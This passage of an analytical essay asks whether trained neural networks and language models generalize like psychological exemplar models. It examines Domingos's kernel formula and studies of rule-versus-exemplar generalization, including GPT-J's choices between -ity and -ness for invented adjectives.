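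Finally, the GCM sums over the instances a person remembers, which researchers often assume are all the instances in the experiment. Memories can fade, and a person who lost them all should no longer be able to categorize by retrieval. Domingos's sum is over all the training data. Calculating it requires the whole data set and a record of the weights throughout training, whereas the network uses only its final weights. An example that the network already gets right has an error near zero and adds almost nothing to the sum, much as in ALCOVE.

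Domingos would reply that the weights still contain the examples as a superposition, so the network matches the query with all of them at once. But a superposition needn't preserve any individual example, as shown by the two pairs of animals that produce the same weights. Some networks do preserve certain examples well enough to reproduce them, so networks can store their examples to different degrees, and the formula doesn't determine how much a given network stores.

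The changing coefficients weaken the precedent most, because they leave the two sums with little in common beyond their general form. However, defenders of the lookup inference can't use this objection against the precedent without damaging their own argument, because its first step relies on the same formula. The absence of stored examples weakens the precedent only if people really do retrieve separate instances. If Ashby and Rosedahl are right, a person who learns a category is like a trained network in that a sum over past examples describes the effect of learned weights. The precedent would then apply to networks more directly, although it would no longer be about remembered instances.

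## Do trained networks generalize as exemplar models do?

A sum over examples can describe a system that has kept none of them, so Domingos's formula doesn't show how a trained network will treat new cases. Researchers have to test that directly, using a method borrowed from psychologists. They find items on which exemplars and rules lead to different answers, then check which answers a network gives.

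### Green circles and blond men

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, built a test around invented labels. Suppose someone learns that a green diamond is a "dax" and a purple diamond is a "fep", and then sees a green circle. Colour is the only clue, so she should say "dax". If she has also seen a purple circle labelled "fep" and looks for the simplest rule, she will still say "dax", because feps come in both shapes and she can ignore shape. An exemplar model with equal attention to colour and shape becomes less likely to answer "dax", because the green circle is as close to the purple circle as to the green diamond. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the GCM's probability of answering "dax" drops from 0.77 to 0.43.

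Dasgupta and colleagues measured this drop in several kinds of program. A Gaussian kernel method showed a large drop and a linear model showed none, as expected if the test works. Small neural networks fell in between, and those with more units were generally closer to the kernel method.

Networks trained on real data showed the drop too. One learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When none of its training reviews contained the word "film", it correctly classified 84 per cent of the test reviews that did. When the word appeared in training only in reviews of the opposite kind, accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Another network classified photographed faces as male or female. It correctly classified about 75 per cent of blond men after training on no blond people, but only about 60 per cent after training that included blond women, even though a rule that ignored hair colour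 would have fitted the added photographs.

The test measures how many features a network relies on, which isn't quite the same as measuring whether it compares new items with old ones. As with the nine cards, shifting attention can make an exemplar model look like a rule model. If the GCM puts all its attention on colour and its sensitivity stays the same, it calls the green circle a dax with a probability of 0.85. Dasgupta and colleagues note that people typically answer "dax" in this situation. So on this task, the networks that looked most like exemplar models were less like people.

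Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave the same test to transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer can use examples from training, which changes its weights, or examples in its input, as when a user types a few solved cases before asking about a new one. After learning the labels in training, a small transformer always gave the rule's answer. When the examples were in its input instead, it gave each label equally often, as an exemplar model would.

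When the examples are in the input, the network has separate instances to use, much like Medin and Schaffer's participants with the cards laid out on the table. But having those instances doesn't determine how a network generalizes. Chan and colleagues trained another small transformer on problems that required a rule, and it applied rules to examples in its input. They also tested language models with words for shapes and colours. A model with 70 billion weights leaned partly towards the rule, while one with a billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar model. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language is full of rule-like patterns and that only larger models pick them up.

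When generalizing from examples learned in training, Dasgupta and colleagues' networks tended to rely on exemplars, whereas Chan and colleagues' transformers followed the rule. The studies used different kinds of network and different stimuli, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

### Pepulativity or pepulativeness

In both studies, a single feature was enough to sort everything correctly, but English word formation is often less regular. English speakers can turn an adjective into a noun by adding *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, but adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* vary, as in "sensitivity" and "attractiveness".

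Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues used these endings for the most detailed comparison so far between a language model and an exemplar model, in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (2025). They chose GPT-J, a 2021 model with about six billion weights, because its training text, the Pile, is public. This let them fit psychological models to the same words GPT-J had learned from.

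The exemplar model was the GCM, which compares the form of a new adjective with that of every stored adjective. The rule model, the Minimal Generalization Learner, starts from individual pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity" and merges them into increasingly general rules. It scores each rule for reliability and applies the highest-scoring one that fits the new word.

The researchers fitted each model twice, once to word types and once to word tokens. A type is a distinct word, and a token is a single occurrence of a word in the text. If "sensitivity" appears a thousand times in the Pile, it counts as one type and a thousand tokens.

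Hofmann and colleagues then generated 200 adjectives, 50 for each ending, including *friquish* and *cormasive*. Neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occur in the Pile, so a lookup table of its words would have no entry for any of them. For each adjective, the researchers used 12 prompts to check which noun GPT-J gave the higher probability. GPT-J gave *-ness* to the *-ish* words 99.7 per cent of the time and *-ity* to the *-able* words 89.3 per cent. Both psychological models always chose the usual ending for these two groups, so they matched GPT-J equally well on them.

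The models make different predictions for the invented adjective *pepulative*. The rule model predicts *pepulativity*, because its rule is that adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*. The GCM fitted to types predicts the same, because for adjectives in *-lative* the Pile has 88 nouns in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*. But some of the adjectives closest to *pepulative* have very common nouns in *-ness*. "Manipulativeness", for example, occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. Each noun counts once as a type, so the two cancel out, but 98 per cent of their tokens end in *-ness*. The GCM fitted to tokens therefore predicts *pepulativeness*, as does GPT-J.

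The table gives the proportion of GPT-J's choices that each model matched for the two variable endings.

| Model | *-ive* | *-ous* |
|---|---|---|
| Rule model, types | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| Rule model, tokens | 0.662 | 0.613 |
| GCM, types | 0.622 | 0.610 |
| GCM, tokens | 0.688 | 0.703 |

The GCM fitted to tokens scored highest for both endings. Its lead was significant over all its rivals for *-ous*, but not over the rule model fitted to tokens for *-ive*. Both leads were small. Over 50 words, 0.046 for *-ous* is a little over two words, and 0.026 for *-ive* is little more than one. The GCM fitted to types did worse than either rule model, so comparison with stored words gave the better account only when frequent words counted for more.

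This is still the most direct support for the precedent from trained networks. A model that Nosofsky developed to explain how people sort things like semicircles predicts a language model's choices about new words at least as well as a good rule model does, though it gets about three choices in ten wrong.

### Does a regular word need a memory?

GPT-J might use exemplars for the variable endings and rules for the regular ones. Some linguists have proposed that people do something similar, using a rule for "walked" and stored memories for "sang". To test whether GPT-J does this, Hofmann and colleagues used real adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to the existing noun and the missing one.

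GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred more than 100 times in training than about those that occurred ten times or fewer, for all ten endings tested and with every prompt. On a rule account, how often a regular noun appeared shouldn't matter, because someone who knows that *-ish* takes *-ness* has no need to store "selfishness". The difference was smallest for the most regular endings. This pattern fits exemplar theory, because a rare noun in *-ishness* has many similar nouns to support it, while a rare noun in *-iveness* also has similar nouns that end in *-ivity*.

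GPT-J's choices also reflected how often individual words appeared in its training data, the Pile. Across 48,995 real adjectives, it favoured the noun that was more common there 89.5 per cent of the time. For adjectives in *-ive*, where the ending is a poor guide to which noun is used, it still did so 84 per cent of the time.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule. For new words, this conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The frequency test used nouns that GPT-J had seen in training, and a system could remember how common "selfishness" is and still apply a rule to *friquish*. The results for *-ive* and *-ous* count against the idea that GPT-J always uses rules for new words. For *-ish*, both theories predict the same noun for every invented adjective, so GPT-J's choices don't distinguish between the theories.

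Hofmann and colleagues describe GPT-J's storage as implicit and distributed over the weights, and the results do not show that the model keeps a separate record of each word. Gradient descent may be enough to explain why tokens matter, since training adjusted the weights further each time "manipulativeness" appeared.

The apparent conflict with Chan and colleagues arises partly from different definitions of "rule". Chan and colleagues say a network follows a rule if it ignores a feature it doesn't need, while Hofmann and colleagues also require that the rule make it unnecessary to store the words it applies to. A network could ignore the unneeded feature and still store every example, as ALCOVE does when it learns to attend to a single dimension but keeps its exemplars.

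The tasks differed as well. Chan and colleagues' transformers learned artificial categories in which one feature always gave the right answer, whereas the ending *-ive* does not determine the right answer for every adjective that has it. Perhaps networks rely on one feature when it predicts the answer perfectly and on similar cases when no feature does, though neither study tested this explanation. An exemplar model with learned attention would do the same.

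### Counting words and counting occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers, most of them university-educated, to choose nouns for the same invented adjectives. The table shows the proportion of words for which each model's choice matched that of the majority of speakers.

| Model | *-ive* | *-ous* |
|---|---|---|
| Rule model, types | 0.720 | 0.560 |
| Rule model, tokens | 0.680 | 0.520 |
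| GCM, types | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| GCM, tokens | 0.700 | 0.520 |
| GPT-J | 0.632 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4 | 0.440 | 0.400 |

An exemplar model again best predicts people's judgments, but this time the model is fitted to types. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people generalize over the words they know, while the language models generalize over every occurrence of those words. Someone who has read "manipulativeness" a hundred times still seems to count it only once when deciding about *pepulative*. Earlier studies of word formation reached the same conclusion about people.

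GPT-4, released two years after GPT-J, agreed with the judges even less often. Hofmann and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models may depend more heavily on token frequencies, but these figures are weak evidence.

Each ending had only 50 words, so GPT-4's score of 0.400 means it matched the judges on 20 of them. Random guessing would match 20 or fewer about one time in ten. The researchers also had to ask GPT-4 for its choice directly, because they couldn't see its probabilities. Even the best model leaves much unexplained, perhaps because the judges' vocabularies differed from the Pile's, or because the GCM compared only the forms of words, not their meanings.

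There is other evidence that frequency strongly affects language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A system that followed the simple rule for counting would do about equally well on both.

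Hofmann and colleagues also looked at rare words with familiar parts. People find "precancellation" familiar even if they have hardly ever seen it, because they recognize its parts. GPT-J gave such words no advantage. But the researchers used the probability GPT-J assigned to a word as a stand-in for familiarity, and a program trained to predict text should give rare words a low probability, however recognizable their parts are.

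Janet Pierrehumbert, the study's senior author, said more broadly in the University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* that language models "do not think as abstractly as humans do". The headline names ChatGPT, but the study tested GPT-J and GPT-4. She means the step of abstracting from many occurrences to one word. She told Ravindran, in *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert*, that people have a kind of mental dictionary and the models do not, which she thinks casts some doubt on calling them intelligent.

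But her remark doesn't support the inference that the models only look things up. She also told Ravindran that she and many other language scientists had once suspected the models of "just memorizing their gigantic training sets", but that the study showed they readily apply what they have learned to new forms. She considers generalizing by analogy one of the things that make the models look human.

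The difference between types and tokens better supports a critic who says that sharing an equation proves little. The GCM fits both people and GPT-J fairly well, but it needs different exemplars for each, and the two versions make different predictions for *pepulative*. A person's exemplar here is a dictionary entry that already merges many encounters with a word, so some of the abstraction happens before the model adds up similarities. Supporters of the precedent can reply that both systems still extend what they know to new words by similarity, and that neither process becomes lookup just because they count different things.

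Transformers have also differed from people in experiments with Spanish verbs, some of which have an irregular stem in only a few forms, as in *conozco* ("I know") and *conozca*, beside the regular *conoces*. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) found that transformers could learn this pattern, but that their preferences for invented verbs differed fundamentally from people's. Training on more realistic frequencies made their sensitivity to similar-sounding verbs more like people's. The people had seen the invented verbs in sentences and the transformers had not, which may account for some of the difference.

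*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested five transformer designs on 15 invented verbs. When a tenth of the training verbs followed the irregular pattern, the transformers produced the expected stem 43 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people. When nine-tenths did, the transformers' accuracy fell to between 32 and 42 per cent. A simple exemplar model should extend a pattern more readily after storing more examples of it, so these networks don't seem to fit that model very well either.

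### Newer models and harder cases

Nobody seems to have repeated Hofmann and colleagues' comparison on a language model from 2025 or 2026. One obstacle, which Ku and colleagues mention, is that many leading developers don't release their training data. Without it, researchers can't fit an exemplar model to what the network has seen.

Researchers can still test newer models on invented words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other models. One task used adjectives like "asleep", which people rarely put before a noun. The models recognized invented adjectives of this type at least 95 per cent of the time, and ordinary invented adjectives at least 90 per cent. The models clearly generalize, but a rule about how the word begins would lead to the same answers as a comparison with "asleep" and "afraid", just as the two methods agree for *friquish*.

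Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tried to keep people from relying on similar words. They taught people an invented verb with sentences of the form "The ___ has always blorked the ___". Participants dragged nouns into the blanks and learned whether they were right. In one experiment, only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked. No known English verb works like this, so participants couldn't borrow the meaning of a familiar one. They then filled in passive sentences, which they had never seen with this verb, about as well as active ones.

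Language models trained on the active sentences did worse on the passive ones. According to Wilson and Frank, the models succeeded only when the nouns suggested a meaning like that of an existing verb. For example, if people "blorked" drinks, the verb might mean something like "sip". This is a problem for the precedent, because the networks apparently depended on similarity to familiar verbs, while the people seemed to go beyond it. But the largest of the named models had only 2.8 billion weights, and Chan and colleagues found that larger models rely more on rules.

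Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, asked whether a language model works like a lookup table. They gave the open model LLaMA3-70B a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. With 24 solved examples in its input, the model gave exactly the right word 89 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a false example that paired a description with a stray letter or a random string, and asked for the word that fitted that same description.

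When the false example was the only one, the model copied it. As the researchers added correct examples for other words, it increasingly gave the right word. A lookup table would have kept returning the listed answer, no matter how many other entries were added. Examples about unrelated words determined whether the model gave the right word or copied the false example, even if, as a defender of the lookup inference could say, the right word was stored in the weights.

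Xu and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to sort items into categories such as animals and food. They sorted about 91 per cent correctly by comparing each item with the average of each category, and an exemplar method did comparably well. The two methods had also performed about equally well in Battleday and colleagues' study of photographs. Because Xu and colleagues applied both methods to the model's activity themselves, the result doesn't show that the model uses either.

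A further experiment, in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), used a task where similarity favours the wrong answer. A network had to predict a cell's next value, which is 1 if the cell's neighbourhood contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neighbourhood has three cells and the pattern 111 never appears in training. The right answer is 1, but changing any one cell makes the number of 1s even, so the three closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all have the answer 0. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3, the GCM would give the right answer a probability of only 0.23.

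The paper proves that nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors must get the missing case wrong, and reports that a small transformer can learn it. The task is artificial, and the paper doesn't claim that large language models solve problems this way. But the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a trained network can only copy the answers of the cases most like the new one.

This is consistent with Domingos's theorem. A transformer trained by gradient descent also has a path kernel, but under that kernel 111 need not be closer to 110 than to 100. The kernel may work more like the squared kernel that gave the area of any rectangle from three stored rectangles.
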